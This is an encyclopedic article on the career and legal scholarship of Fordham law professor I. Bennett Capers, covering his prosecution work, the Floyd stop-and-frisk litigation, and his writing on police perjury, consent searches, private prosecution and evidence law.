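# I. Bennett Capers: career and legal scholarship, from federal prosecutor to Fordham law professor

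## Education, prosecution and teaching career

I. Bennett Capers is an American law professor at Fordham University in New York and a former federal prosecutor. He writes about race and policing, the power of prosecutors, the rules of evidence and police technology. He prosecuted cases in Manhattan from 1995 to 2004. He has taught law since 2005, first at Hofstra, then at Brooklyn Law School, and at Fordham since 2020. In 2013 a federal judge chose him to chair a council of academics during the court-ordered reform of stop and frisk, the police practice of briefly stopping people on suspicion and patting some of them down for weapons.

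### Education and legal practice

Before turning to law, Capers studied English literature at Princeton, graduating cum laude in June 1988, according to his 2023 CV. The CV also lists a semester in London on Victorian literature and study in art history at the School of Visual Arts in New York. He remained interested in literature and art as a law professor, and two of his first articles in that role, both from 2006, concern Andy Warhol's *Electric Chair* and the trial of Bigger Thomas, the protagonist of Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*.

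Capers received his law degree from Columbia in October 1991. That year the *Columbia Law Review* published his student note, "Sex(ual Orientation) and Title VII". Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Its text does not mention sexual orientation, and the US Supreme Court did not hold until 2020 that the ban on sex discrimination protects gay workers. According to Capers, the Supreme Court of India cited the note in *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India*, the 2018 judgment that decriminalized consensual gay sex between adults.

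From September 1991 to October 1992, Capers clerked for Judge John S. Martin Jr. of the Southern District of New York, the federal district covering Manhattan, the Bronx and several counties to the north. He then spent two years at the law firm Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton. From January 1995 to June 2004, he was an Assistant U.S. Attorney in the Southern District.

An Assistant U.S. Attorney works under the U.S. Attorney who runs the office for one judicial district, prosecuting federal crimes or representing the federal government in civil cases. In criminal cases, an assistant works with federal agents to gather evidence, recommends charges, asks a grand jury for an indictment, negotiates a plea or tries the case, and then argues about the sentence. Preet Bharara, who later ran the Manhattan office, organized a book about its work by much the same stages, which the Publishers Weekly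 review *Doing Justice* lists as inquiry, accusation, judgment and punishment. Jurors see only the judgment stage, and the discretion that prosecutors exercise out of jurors' sight later became one of Capers's main subjects.

Capers tried several racketeering cases. Federal racketeering law lets prosecutors charge people with running or taking part in an enterprise, such as a gang or a crime family, through a pattern of crimes, so a single trial can cover years of conduct. According to his Fordham Law School faculty biography, *Bennett Capers*, this work earned him a nomination for the Department of Justice's Director's Award in 2004. Fordham does not name the cases. He is a different person from Robert L. Capers, a former U.S. Attorney for the Eastern District of New York.

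After a year as a senior litigation associate at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, from July 2004 to July 2005, he left practice for teaching.

### Hofstra and Brooklyn

His first academic post was at Hofstra University's law school on Long Island, where he taught from August 2005 to August 2012. He started as an associate professor, served as an associate dean in 2010–11 and became a full professor in August 2011. Some short biographies omit Hofstra, which makes his teaching career appear to begin in 2012. *Professor Bennett Capers Named John D. Feerick Research Chair* (DeGregorio, 2022) and the American Law Institute's *I. Bennett Capers* both go straight from federal prosecution to Brooklyn Law School.

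Capers made his name as a scholar between 2006 and 2012, when he published more than a dozen articles and essays, including his early work on race and the Fourth Amendment, police perjury and rape law. In 2009, Hofstra gave him its Stessin Prize for outstanding scholarly publication.

He moved to Brooklyn Law School in September 2012 and held its Stanley A. August professorship from 2015 until July 2020. There, and later at Fordham, he taught evidence, criminal law, criminal procedure, and a course called Race, Gender, and Crime. He was Teacher of the Year once at Hofstra and twice at Brooklyn. He has been a visiting professor at Texas (2016), Boston University (2017), Yale (2022) and Columbia (2023).

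### The legal background

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it binds city and state police as well as federal agents. To arrest someone, police generally need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect has committed a crime.

Stop and frisk rests on a lower standard, which the Supreme Court set in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) laid out the rules in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*. An officer may briefly detain a person on reasonable suspicion, backed by facts the officer can state, that crime is afoot. A stop has taken place if a reasonable person would not have felt free to end the encounter. Even during a lawful stop, a frisk is unlawful unless the officer also reasonably suspects that the person is armed and dangerous.

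Critical race theory grew out of the work of Derrick Bell and other American law professors in the 1970s and 1980s. Its adherents study how law creates and maintains racial inequality, including through rules that do not mention race. They often write in the first person and tell stories to make a legal point. Capers has written in this tradition throughout his career. He edited *Critical Race Judgments* (2022) with Devon Carbado, Robin Lenhardt and Angela Onwuachi-Willig. In the book, scholars rewrite well-known court opinions to show how critical race theorists might have decided the cases. DeGregorio reports that Capers wanted to show that the theory can uphold principles on which American democracy rests.

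### Floyd v. City of New York

*Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action that Black and Hispanic New Yorkers filed in January 2008, was the largest court test of stop and frisk. The plaintiffs argued that police were stopping people without reasonable suspicion, in violation of the Fourth Amendment, and choosing them by race, in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. They did not ask the court to end the practice. Scheindlin held a nine-week trial without a jury in 2013 and ruled against the city on both claims on August 12.

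Much of the evidence was statistical, and neither side disputed the basic counts. Police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and the yearly number rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011. Officers frisked the person in 52% of stops, about 2.3 million times, and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks. They found guns in about 0.1% of all stops. Six percent of stops ended in an arrest and another 6% in a summons. Police took no further action in the remaining 88%.

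The figures by race, again from Scheindlin, were these:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Share of city population, 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Stops in which officers recorded using force | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| Stops in which officers seized a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops in which officers seized other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

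The first two rows do not prove discrimination by themselves, and the parties disagreed about the right comparison. The city's experts compared the people stopped with the people whom crime reports described as suspects. Scheindlin rejected that benchmark because nearly nine in ten stops led to no charge, and there is no reason to assume that innocent people in an area resemble its criminal suspects. She preferred the method of the plaintiffs' expert, Jeffrey Fagan, who found that a neighborhood's racial makeup predicted the number of stops even after he controlled for its population and crime rate.

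The last two rows show that stops of white people turned up weapons and contraband slightly more often than stops of Black people, which should not happen if officers required equal grounds for suspicion from everyone. Fagan also found that, other things being equal, the odds that a stop would lead to any further enforcement were 8% lower when the person was Black. Scheindlin concluded that police were probably stopping Black people on weaker grounds.

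On the Fourth Amendment claim, she found that at least 200,000 stops, under 5% of the total, lacked reasonable suspicion, but she thought the true number was far higher. The data came from forms on which officers ticked boxes to explain their own stops. Fagan had given them the benefit of the doubt by not counting a stop as apparently unjustified if the only boxes ticked were "furtive movements" and "high crime area". The trial also covered 19 individual stops of 12 people. She held nine of the stops and their frisks unconstitutional, found only the frisk unlawful in five more, and ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case in the other five. She stressed that she was not deciding whether stop and frisk reduced crime.

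Her remedies included an independent monitor, a trial of body-worn cameras in one precinct per borough, and a "joint remedial process" in which a facilitator would work out further reforms with the police and the communities they stopped most. On September 17 she refused to suspend these orders while the city appealed. The next day she created an Academic Advisory Council, chaired by Capers. The council was to assist the facilitator, Nicholas Turner of the Vera Institute of Justice, according to Brooklyn Law School Library's *Court Appoints Stop Frisk Advisory Council*. Its members were unpaid. Courthouse News counted twelve members, but the Brooklyn Law School Library names thirteen, including Capers.

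The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that Scheindlin had set up the council without notifying or consulting the police department, and that nearly all its members came from the wing of academia that sees racism as a predominant feature of American society. That description roughly fit Capers, who had been writing about race and policing for years and had an op-ed, "Moving Beyond Stop-and-Frisk", in the *New York Times* on the day of the ruling. The council was advisory, however, and the court kept the power to order reforms.

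The process stopped within six weeks. On October 31, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit suspended Scheindlin's orders and removed her from the case. Three judges explained why in *In re Reassignment of Cases* (2013). At a December 2007 hearing in an earlier case, she had urged lawyers to file a new suit over racial profiling and told them she would accept it as related, which meant it would be assigned to her. She also gave press interviews while her decision in *Floyd* was pending. The judges found no actual bias and took no view on the merits, but held that a reasonable observer might question her impartiality.

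The appeals court never heard the merits of the case. New York settled with the plaintiffs in early 2014 and moved to withdraw its appeal, and the reforms went ahead under a new judge, Analisa Torres. That November she named the retired judge Ariel Belen as the new facilitator. His report is *New York City Joint Remedial Process* (Belen, 2018). The first court monitor, Peter Zimroth, served until his death in November 2021, and Torres (2022) appointed the lawyer Mylan Denerstein to succeed him. In 2023 Capers still listed himself as the council's chair.

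### Other public service

From 2014 to 2016 Capers was a commissioner of New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city agency that investigates and judges complaints of excessive force, abuse of authority and discourtesy by police officers. The board can recommend discipline, but the police commissioner makes the final decision.

In 2018 he became a fellow of the Policing Project at New York University's law school, which works with police departments and communities on how the public should govern policing. The Policing Project's *Bennett Capers* lists him as a Senior Technology Fellow, and he has written related articles on police surveillance. From 2018 to 2022 he also directed research for a criminal justice committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states. Governor Andrew Cuomo twice appointed him to committees that screen candidates for judgeships.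 Since 2012 he has been a member of the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many courts follow.

### Fordham

Capers joined Fordham in September 2020 and directs its Center on Race, Law, and Justice. That autumn he became co-chair of the law school's strategic planning on diversity, and the following spring he helped analyze a study of the school's racial climate.

He has held two named chairs at Fordham. In August 2022 the school made him the John D. Feerick Research Chair, a rotating position for scholars of high distinction. DeGregorio mentions that the online edition of the *California Law Review* was also publishing a symposium of essays about his work that year. In 2023 he became the Stanley D. and Nikki Waxberg Chair. Rizvic (2023), in *Fordham Law Celebrates New Faculty Chairs*, notes that he was only its second holder, after the late Joel Reidenberg. In his CV,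 Capers puts the Waxberg title above the words "September 2020 to Present", but September 2020 is when he arrived at Fordham.

Joseph Landau, the new dean, made Capers associate dean for research from July 1, 2024. A colleague, Ben Zipursky, filled in that autumn while Capers was on sabbatical, according to Fordham Law News' *Incoming Dean Joseph Landau Announces New Leadership Team*. Capers appears to have kept all three of his positions since. The Stanford Humanities Center's profile *Bennett Capers*, still online in August 2026, lists him as associate dean, Waxberg professor and director of the Fordham center.

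Capers still draws on his years as a prosecutor in his public commentary. In March 2025 he wrote in *Slate* about the federal corruption case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, which his old office had brought and the Trump administration wanted to drop. Judge Dale Ho had asked an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to argue against the government's motion. Clement recommended dismissing the case with prejudice, so that no one could revive it. In the extract reprinted in Fordham Law News' *Slate* (2025), Capers objects that this was hardly an opposing argument, since it would free Adams from the charges permanently. Ho dismissed the case with prejudice in April.

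Capers's book about prosecutors, *The Prosecutor's Turn*, shares its title with an article he published in 2016. In his CV, he expected Metropolitan Books to publish the book in 2023. Columbia Law School's profile *Bennett Capers*, which mentions the deanship he took up in 2024, still lists it as forthcoming, as does the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bennett Capers*. Until it is published, readers have to rely on his law review articles for his argument about prosecutors.

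## Race, police powers and prosecutors

Capers wrote three articles about the police, in 2008, 2011 and 2018, which examine what officers do on the street and when they testify, and what judges let them do. In a fourth article, from 2020, he turned to prosecutors and called for an end to public prosecution as Americans know it.

### Police perjury and equal citizenship

"Testilying" is police slang for lying under oath, often at a hearing on whether a search was legal. Courts generally bar evidence that police found through an unconstitutional search. So an officer who searches a man's pockets without good reason and finds drugs has a motive to testify that the man dropped them on the pavement. The judge must then decide whether to believe the officer or a defendant who did have the drugs.

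In "Crime, Legitimacy, and Testilying" (2008), Capers connects police perjury to crime. His argument relies on the idea that people obey the law partly because they see the authorities as legitimate, not only because they fear punishment. People who watch an officer lie and a judge accept the lie lose some of their belief in that legitimacy, so they have less reason to obey the law or help the police. This last step is the least secure because the amount of crime that perjury causes is hard to measure. Surveys link trust in the police to willingness to obey the law, but a successful lie leaves no record.

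"Rethinking the Fourth Amendment" (2011) begins with a history that Capers summarizes again in *Criminal Procedure and the Good Citizen* (2018). Between the 1920s and the 1960s, the Supreme Court created many of the protections suspects now have, largely because of how police and courts treated Black people, especially in the South. In *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), for example, it threw out confessions that officers had obtained by whipping Black suspects. Capers even counts *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), which gave poor defendants the right to a free lawyer, as a case about race. Gideon was white, but the ruling mattered most to Black defendants.

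Later decisions made it harder to raise race in Fourth Amendment cases. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), police may stop a driver for any real traffic violation, even if they only want an excuse to look for something else. A driver who suspects a racial motive has to bring an equal protection claim, which generally requires showing that officers treated similar people of another race differently, and few drivers can find out whom an officer let pass. Capers's "equality principle" would make race part of Fourth Amendment analysis again by having judges ask whether a police power leaves people equal as citizens, as well as how far it intrudes on privacy.

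His best evidence is a traffic-stop study by the political scientists Charles Epp, Steven Maynard-Moody and Donald Haider-Markel. Capers reports that they found no racial disparity when officers were enforcing traffic safety. When officers used minor violations as a reason to investigate, Black drivers were 2.7 times as likely as white drivers to be stopped and more than five times as likely to have their cars searched. Other studies found that searches of Black drivers turned up contraband no more often than searches of white drivers. Differences in driving cannot easily explain a gap that appears mainly where officers have the most discretion.

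In *Whren*, the Court held that selective enforcement should be challenged under the Equal Protection Clause rather than the Fourth Amendment, but it did not deny that such enforcement is wrong. Moving the question is also difficult in practice because a single stop rarely reveals a pattern. The plaintiffs in *Floyd* needed years of litigation and millions of police forms to prove one. Capers himself notes that excluding evidence does nothing for innocent people, because police found nothing on them to exclude.

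### The good citizen

For the 2018 essay, Capers collected remarks about citizens from the Supreme Court's criminal procedure opinions. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Court required police to warn suspects in custody of their right to silence, but it also called it "an act of responsible citizenship" to give police whatever information one has. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), it said that the community has a real interest in encouraging people to consent to searches. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it let police treat flight from them in a high-crime area as grounds for a stop. Capers combines these remarks into a mock guide to good citizenship, in which the ideal citizen answers questions, opens his bag, never runs and, if he wants a lawyer, asks for one unambiguously.

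Capers objects to the Court's version of good citizenship because it consists largely of giving up the rights that the same opinions define, not because he opposes good citizenship or helping the police as such.

Capers thinks opinions that few people read can still change behavior because their message spreads through police training, news reports, television dramas, driver's education and, above all, encounters with police officers. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that modern institutions control people by watching them and setting norms, which people then apply to themselves. On this account, people agree to a search because they have learned that decent citizens do.

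Almost all the cases Capers relies on involved Black or Hispanic defendants, though the Court often did not mention this. He argues that people whom officers are quick to suspect must do extra "citizenship work", meaning they must be more deferential than white people to get the same treatment. His parents told him to say "sir", keep his head down, never run, never ask why and never bring up his rights. Following this advice may get a child home safely, but it requires the child not to use the rights of an equal citizen.

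Capers sometimes reads the cases too harshly. He writes that good citizens are supposed to obey even patently unlawful orders. In *California v. Hodari D.* (1991), the Court said that obeying an order to stop is almost always the responsible course, but its reason was that people on the street have no ready way to tell which orders are unlawful.

### The bus search in Drayton

In Tallahassee in 1999, three police officers boarded a Greyhound bus traveling from Fort Lauderdale to Detroit. One knelt on the driver's seat, facing the passengers, another stood at the back, and the third worked his way along the aisle, asking about luggage. He asked Christopher Drayton and his companion, Clifton Brown, whether he could search their bag and then their bodies, but did not tell them they could refuse. Both men agreed, and he found cocaine under their clothes.

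The Supreme Court upheld the searches in *United States v. Drayton* (2002). It held that police had not seized the passengers, because a reasonable person would have felt free to end the encounter, and that the men had consented voluntarily. In the passages Capers quotes, the Court said that passengers cooperate because they know it makes them and those around them safer. It called officers' uniforms a "cause for assurance, not discomfort", although the officers on this bus wore plain clothes. It also said that citizens who tell police their wishes reinforce the rule of law.

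Capers concludes that if consent makes everyone safer, only a bad citizen would refuse. He also concludes that although the government is supposed to prove that consent was voluntary, the Court has favored the government by assuming that passengers want to help. He adds that he pictures the people who spend 32 hours on such a bus as mostly poor, Black or brown.

A defender of consent searches could answer largely from the same opinion. The Court said that consent deserves "a weight and dignity of its own". An officer who asks, and must accept a refusal, treats the passenger as entitled to decide. Passengers also have an interest in a bus free of weapons. The Court had also said in *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), another bus case, that refusing to cooperate does not by itself give police grounds to detain someone. The sentence about safety describes why passengers cooperate and does not condemn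 those who refuse.

The facts of *Drayton* make that description hard to believe. Two men with cocaine under their clothes had strong reason to refuse a search, and they are unlikely to have agreed for the safety of the other passengers. But their consent gives little support to Capers's use of Foucault either, because the pressure of an officer leaning over a seated passenger while a colleague watches from the front may be enough to explain it. Capers thinks such pressure probably matters far less than years of lessons in good citizenship, but he offers no evidence comparing the two.

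The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people consent because of pressure in the moment, requiring officers to tell them they can refuse might help, though the Court declined to require this in *Schneckloth*. If they consent because they have learned to defer, judges would have to change the conduct they praise. Capers wants the law to leave room for people to question officers, assert their rights and say no without punishment. A review in Jotwell (2020), an online journal of legal scholarship, connects this view to Martin Luther King Jr. and the civil rights movement, whose members showed good citizenship by insisting on their rights.

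Capers's main example is Sandra Bland, a Black woman whom a Texas state trooper stopped in July 2015 for failing to signal. When the trooper asked her to put out her cigarette, she asked why she had to, since she was in her own car. He ordered her out and, when she refused, dragged her from the car. She died in jail days later, by suicide according to the authorities. Capers interprets her question as a challenge to the whole body of law that gave the trooper such discretion, though he admits that he draws partly on his own experience.

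Capers argues that the injury from one unjustified stop is usually too small to support a lawsuit, so most innocent people never get a hearing. This is a strong reply to the many officers who would say that the roadside is the wrong place to argue and that a driver should obey first and complain later.

### Citations in court

In his CV, Capers lists fourteen court decisions that cite his work, most of them about criminal procedure. He does not indicate whether the citations appear in majority or separate opinions, and a citation does not mean the court adopted his argument. In *State v. Brown* (2019), which he lists as citing two of his articles, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the kind of pretextual traffic stop that he criticizes.

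In *United States v. Weaver* (2020), which Capers lists in connection with the 2018 essay, a divided panel of the Second Circuit ruled for a passenger whom Syracuse police had frisked during a traffic stop. But the full court reheard the case and upheld the search in 2021.

In *Thompson v. Clark*, Larry Thompson refused to let police into his Brooklyn apartment without a warrant, and they forced their way in and arrested him. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he sued. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, cited Capers in the court's opinion. Appeals court precedent required signs that the charges had ended because Thompson was innocent, so Weinstein ruled against him on his malicious prosecution claim. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2022 and revived the claim, for reasons unrelated to Capers's essay.

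### Against prosecutors

Capers's 2016 article, "The Prosecutor's Turn", came out of a symposium on regulating plea bargaining. Capers first presented it as "After Lafler and Frye", a reference to two Supreme Court decisions from 2012. Those decisions entitle defendants to competent advice from their lawyers about plea offers, but do little to limit what prosecutors can offer or threaten.

In *Against Prosecutors*, Capers (2020) went much further and questioned whether the state should control prosecution at all. He summarizes the history of prosecution in *Maybe, If*, a short later essay in Inquest. The common law treated a crime mainly as a wrong to the victim. The victim, or a friend or relative, arrested the offender and brought the case, and a court settled it much as it would a contract dispute. Victims could seek punishment, money, the return of their property or an apology, or they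 could show mercy and stay out of court. Connecticut began the move to public prosecution in 1704, and other states followed gradually.

Angela J. Davis, a law professor and former public defender, describes a harsher system in *The Perils of Private Prosecutions* (2022). She was one of seven scholars who responded to Capers in an online symposium of the California Law Review. In colonial America, she writes, victims had to investigate and prosecute their own cases or pay someone else to do it. A convicted defendant who could not afford restitution might have to work as the victim's servant. A victim who did not want the labor had to pay to keep the defendant in jail. Historians disagree about how far the system shut out the poor.

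Capers uses this history to show that public prosecution is not inevitable, but he does not want to restore the colonial system. His first objection to the present system is that the prosecutor, rather than the victim, decides whether there will be a case and how it will end. Someone who has been robbed, for example, may want only an apology and the return of the stolen property.

He also thinks the monopoly is unfair to defendants. Prosecutors speak for "the People", which invites jurors to see the defendant as an outsider. Prosecutors also have great leverage in plea bargaining. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a prosecutor offered five years to a man charged with passing a forged check for $88.30, then carried out a threat to seek a life sentence when the man refused to plead guilty. The Supreme Court allowed it. About 94% of state felony convictions and 97% of federal ones come from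 plea bargains, according to Davis. Finally, because the state can cast itself as the victim, it can prosecute conduct that has no other victim, such as drug possession.

Capers proposes a system in which victims would decide whether to bring charges, which ones to bring and how to resolve the case. The state would help pay for private prosecutions and provide "prosecutor-advocates" to assist victims. Judges and grand juries, the panels of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a charge, would screen out malicious cases. Public prosecutors would still handle crimes in which the state itself is the victim, such as tax fraud. Most victimless crimes would go unprosecuted.

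In *Still Against Prosecutors*, his reply to the symposium, Capers (2022) connects the proposal to his own years as a prosecutor. He remembers loving closing arguments and being on his feet before the judge had finished offering him a recess. Each conviction was "another notch in my belt". He writes that he and his colleagues rarely thought about victims with compassion, and treated them as witnesses and a means to an end. Even when he moved witnesses out of state in violent gang cases, he did so less out of concern for them than to make sure they would testify. He says he might not have put it so crudely at the time. His view changed after he became an academic, reflected on a prosecutor's power and learned how recent public prosecutors are.

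This testimony is frank, but it describes one unusual office. State and local courts handle about 90% of American criminal cases, and some of the cases Capers mentions, such as insider trading, have no obvious individual victim to put in charge of the prosecution.

### Money, vengeance and defendants' rights

Davis fears that private prosecution would favor victims with money and education. Many poor victims already miss meetings with prosecutors because they cannot afford the fare or a day off work, and she doubts they could run their own cases. Public funding and prosecutor-advocates address part of this objection, and Capers also thinks lawyers exaggerate how much skill prosecution takes. But paying for a lawyer does not give a victim more time or protect her from retaliation.

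Davis also points out that victims would treat similar defendants differently. One robbery victim might want prison for a first offender, while another might accept restitution from a man with a long record. Capers replies that similar defendants already get different treatment. That is true, but a district attorney can at least set a policy for the whole office, and voters can remove a district attorney who applies it unfairly. Davis concedes that voters rarely do. Prosecutors make their most important decisions behind closed doors, and one study found that prosecutors ran unopposed 80% of the time.

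Some victims would want revenge, and a few would make false accusations. Davis doubts that grand juries would stop them, because grand juries now approve almost everything that prosecutors bring. Roger Fairfax, another symposium participant, would strengthen grand juries and keep public prosecutors. Capers is also willing to strengthen them, but thinks this will not work while prosecutors choose the witnesses and explain the law to the jurors. His plan has a similar weakness, since it relies on grand juries to check private accusers who would also want an indictment.

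There is some evidence that most victims are not vengeful. In a national survey that Davis cites, victims preferred alternatives such as treatment or community service to prison alone by three to one. But they were giving a general opinion, not deciding what should happen to the person who had hurt them.

Other victims might show mercy because they have little choice. In 1984, Davis defended a man who had severely beaten his wife with a carpet sweeper. The wife had small children and no job, and she asked the court to drop the case. The prosecutor threatened to have her arrested if she missed the trial, and the judge promised to lock her up to make her testify. Davis eventually persuaded the prosecutor to dismiss the case if the husband completed a treatment program. Capers objects to just this kind of conduct by prosecutors, but Davis argues that if the decision had been the wife's, there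 would have been no case and no treatment, and her husband would probably have beaten her again.

The legal historian Carolyn Ramsey makes the general point that poverty and dependence limit what abused women can choose. Capers agrees and does not claim that his proposal would do more to solve those problems. He still thinks it is better to let women decide than to override them. This is a moral position, so evidence about later violence might not change it.

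Rape is usually prosecuted too little. In his Inquest essay, Capers cites research by Corey Rayburn Yung, who estimated that about a million reported rapes disappeared from official records between 1995 and 2012. The figure mainly reflects undercounting by police, so taking power from prosecutors would not be enough. Yung, the most sympathetic of the seven, suggests letting private cases bypass uncooperative police, and Capers accepts the amendment.

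Defendants may have the most to lose. As Davis notes, the Supreme Court has said that a federal prosecutor's job is to see justice done, not simply to win. Public prosecutors must also give the defense evidence that helps the accused. Victims have no such duty of fairness, and Capers does not explain in his reply who would be responsible for disclosing evidence. Benjamin Levin, who wants to move away from criminal punishment altogether, objects that a defendant would face the same prison whether a victim or a prosecutor sent him there. Capers answers that his plan might or might not reduce incarceration, and that the only way to know is to try it. He suggests that individual jurisdictions could adopt it gradually and reverse it if it failed.

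Capers can leave that question open because reducing incarceration is only his second goal, after returning power to the people. Jeffrey Bellin, who cares more about reducing incarceration, argues that legislators, police, judges and parole boards all share responsibility for mass incarceration, so prosecutors are an indirect target. Much of the reduction Capers expects would come from ending drug prosecutions, which legislatures could do by repealing drug laws, without giving victims any control.

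Davis would rather elect better prosecutors. She points to Philadelphia, where the jail population fell by almost 30% during Larry Krasner's first term as district attorney. But by her count, fewer than 100 of the country's more than 2,300 chief prosecutors belonged to the reform movement in 2022, and Capers doubts that even they can change a system built around punishment. Jenia Turner, who compared the role of victims in several European countries, proposes the smaller step of letting victims challenge a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. Capers dismisses this as tinkering, though it would give robbery and rape victims some of the power he wants for them. It would not help a victim who wants prosecutors to drop a case.

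Interest in private prosecution extends beyond the left. In May 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) published a call to revive it, citing public authorities' failure to protect the victims of Larry Nassar, the gymnastics doctor who sexually abused his patients.

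## Evidence law, race and rape trials

In an American trial, the judge decides what evidence jurors may hear, applying the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, or a state code that usually follows them. Evidence must be relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less likely (Rule 401). The judge can still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof (Rule 403). Rule 404 generally forbids lawyers to argue that a person committed this crime because he has a bad character or committed other crimes. So at a burglary trial, jurors usually do not learn that the defendant has an earlier burglary conviction, even though it might persuade them.

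### Evidence that nobody offers

In *Evidence Without Rules*, Capers (2018) argues that jurors also rely on things that no lawyer formally offers and no judge screens, such as how a witness dresses, the defendant's race, whether he looks sorry and whether his children are crying in the gallery.

Lawyers use clothing to influence jurors. Defense lawyers put clients in suits and sometimes in glasses, and some public defenders keep suits to lend. Prosecutors often have plainclothes officers testify in uniform. The Manhattan office where Capers worked favored plain suits for its lawyers and encouraged frayed cuffs as a sign of hard work and public service. These details also affect cases that never reach trial, because both sides negotiate pleas based partly on how a jury might react.

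Capers worries most about race. In one experiment he cites, Justin Levinson and Danielle Young gave mock jurors more than twenty pieces of evidence, including a photo of a masked gunman whose hand and forearm were visible. The gunman's skin was dark for some jurors and light for others, and this changed how they judged ambiguous evidence and whether they thought the defendant was guilty.

In another study, researchers asked jurors in death penalty cases whether the defendant had seemed sorry during the trial. When a Black defendant had killed a white victim, 85% of white jurors said no, compared with 47% of Black jurors. When both defendant and victim were white, the figures were 72% and 56%.

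The Georgia death penalty statistics he cites are weaker evidence about jurors. A death sentence was 4.3 times as likely when the victim was white as when the victim was Black, after researchers controlled for 39 nonracial variables. Capers concludes that jurors use race to judge a victim's worth. But he also reports that prosecutors sought death in 70% of cases with a Black defendant and a white victim, and in 15% of those with a Black defendant and a Black victim, so prosecutors' decisions account for part of the gap.

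### The same testimony in two trials

Suppose a uniformed officer gives identical testimony in two trials, saying that he chased the defendant and saw him throw away a gun. In one, the defendant is white and wears a suit and glasses, and his wife and children sit behind him. In the other, the defendant is Black and wears baggy jeans, and the gallery is empty. Neither defendant testifies.

| What might influence the jurors | Rule of evidence | What happens |
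|---|---|---|
| The officer's account | 401, 403 and 602 (a witness needs personal knowledge) | Jurors hear it in both trials |
| An old conviction | 404 | The judge normally excludes it |
| A guess that the Black defendant has a record | None in practice | Nobody offered it, so nobody objects |
| The wife's testimony that prison would break up the family | 401 and 403 | The judge excludes it |
| The wife and children crying in the gallery | None in practice | Jurors see them |
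| A friend's testimony that the white defendant is law-abiding | 404 and 405 | The defense may offer it, and prosecutors may rebut it |
| The suit and glasses | None in practice | Jurors see them, and prosecutors have no witness to cross-examine |
| Each defendant's race | None in practice | Jurors see it before they hear a word of evidence |

The Constitution covers a few extreme cases. For example, the state cannot force a defendant to stand trial in prison clothes, but it has no duty to provide him with a good suit.

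If the first jury acquits and the second convicts, the second defendant will have trouble finding out why. When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) bars nearly all juror testimony about deliberations. The Supreme Court refused to make an exception even for jurors who had reportedly used drugs during a trial. It made one in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), where a juror had said of the defendant, "I think he did it because he's Mexican," but that exception doesn't help a defendant when a juror thinks the same thing without saying it.

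### Whether instructions can work

Capers proposes a strongly worded instruction telling jurors to consider only the evidence the judge has admitted. It would explicitly tell them to ignore race, gender, class, clothing and spectators. Jurors would also take a checklist of the witnesses and exhibits into the jury room, with a written order to consider nothing else.

His larger proposal is to define evidence as anything that may come to a juror's attention and affect deliberations. Lawyers could then object under Rule 403 to a surgeon's white coat, or to spectators at a rape trial wearing buttons that say "Women Against Rape". But witnesses have to wear something, families may attend, and nobody can hide a defendant's race. In most cases the judge could only warn jurors, so this proposal also depends on jury instructions.

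In experiments, mock jurors have often let information affect their verdicts after a judge told them to ignore it, but Capers relies on more hopeful work. David Sklansky, a law professor who reviewed past studies in 2013, concluded that instructions about evidence are not futile and that even partial compliance helps. In a 2015 study by Elizabeth Ingriselli, an instruction against bias significantly changed mock jurors' verdicts when they heard it before the evidence. Capers also cites a 2014 test for the National Center for State Courts, in which an instruction on implicit bias reduced the disparity between Black and white defendants when the victim was Black.

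These findings support an early warning more than they support the instruction Capers drafted, which a judge would read at the end of the trial. He also imagines judges giving warnings during the trial. Even then, instructions are likely to work better against sympathy than against racial bias. A juror who knows she pities the defendant's children can try to set that pity aside, but much of Capers's evidence about race concerns associations that people do not know they are making.

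Judges might also struggle to tell which side a detail helps. Capers reports that when Ric Simmons was a prosecutor in the Manhattan District Attorney's Office in the 1990s, his superiors wanted officers to testify in suits because they thought Manhattan jurors disliked the police. If experienced prosecutors disagree about whether a uniform helps them, a judge can only guess at its prejudicial effect. The reform could also hurt some defendants, since a family in the gallery is one of the few unscreened influences that tend to help them.

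Capers draws partly on his experience as a Black man and a former prosecutor to answer those who would leave the present system alone. He writes that it may be fine for some people, but it does not seem fine to him when he thinks about whom jurors believe and whom they convict. He also argues more generally that the legal system should at least be able to explain why it screens some of what jurors consider and ignores the rest.

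### Rape shield laws

Rape shield laws generally keep a complainant's sexual history out of sexual assault trials. Congress added one to the federal rules in 1978, and every state now has a version. Most have exceptions; Indiana's, for example, allows evidence of past sex with the defendant or of sexual activity showing that someone else committed the act.

Before these laws, lawyers could use a woman's past sex outside marriage as evidence that she had consented this time. New York passed its shield law in 1975. Judge Madeline Singas's dissent in *People v Regan* (2023) quotes a memo in which the bill's sponsor said such evidence was rarely relevant and served only to harass the woman and confuse jurors. A state official added that women were reluctant to pursue their attackers because they feared humiliating cross-examination. This fear is the strongest argument for shield laws because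 it can keep a woman from testifying at all, however fair the jury would have been.

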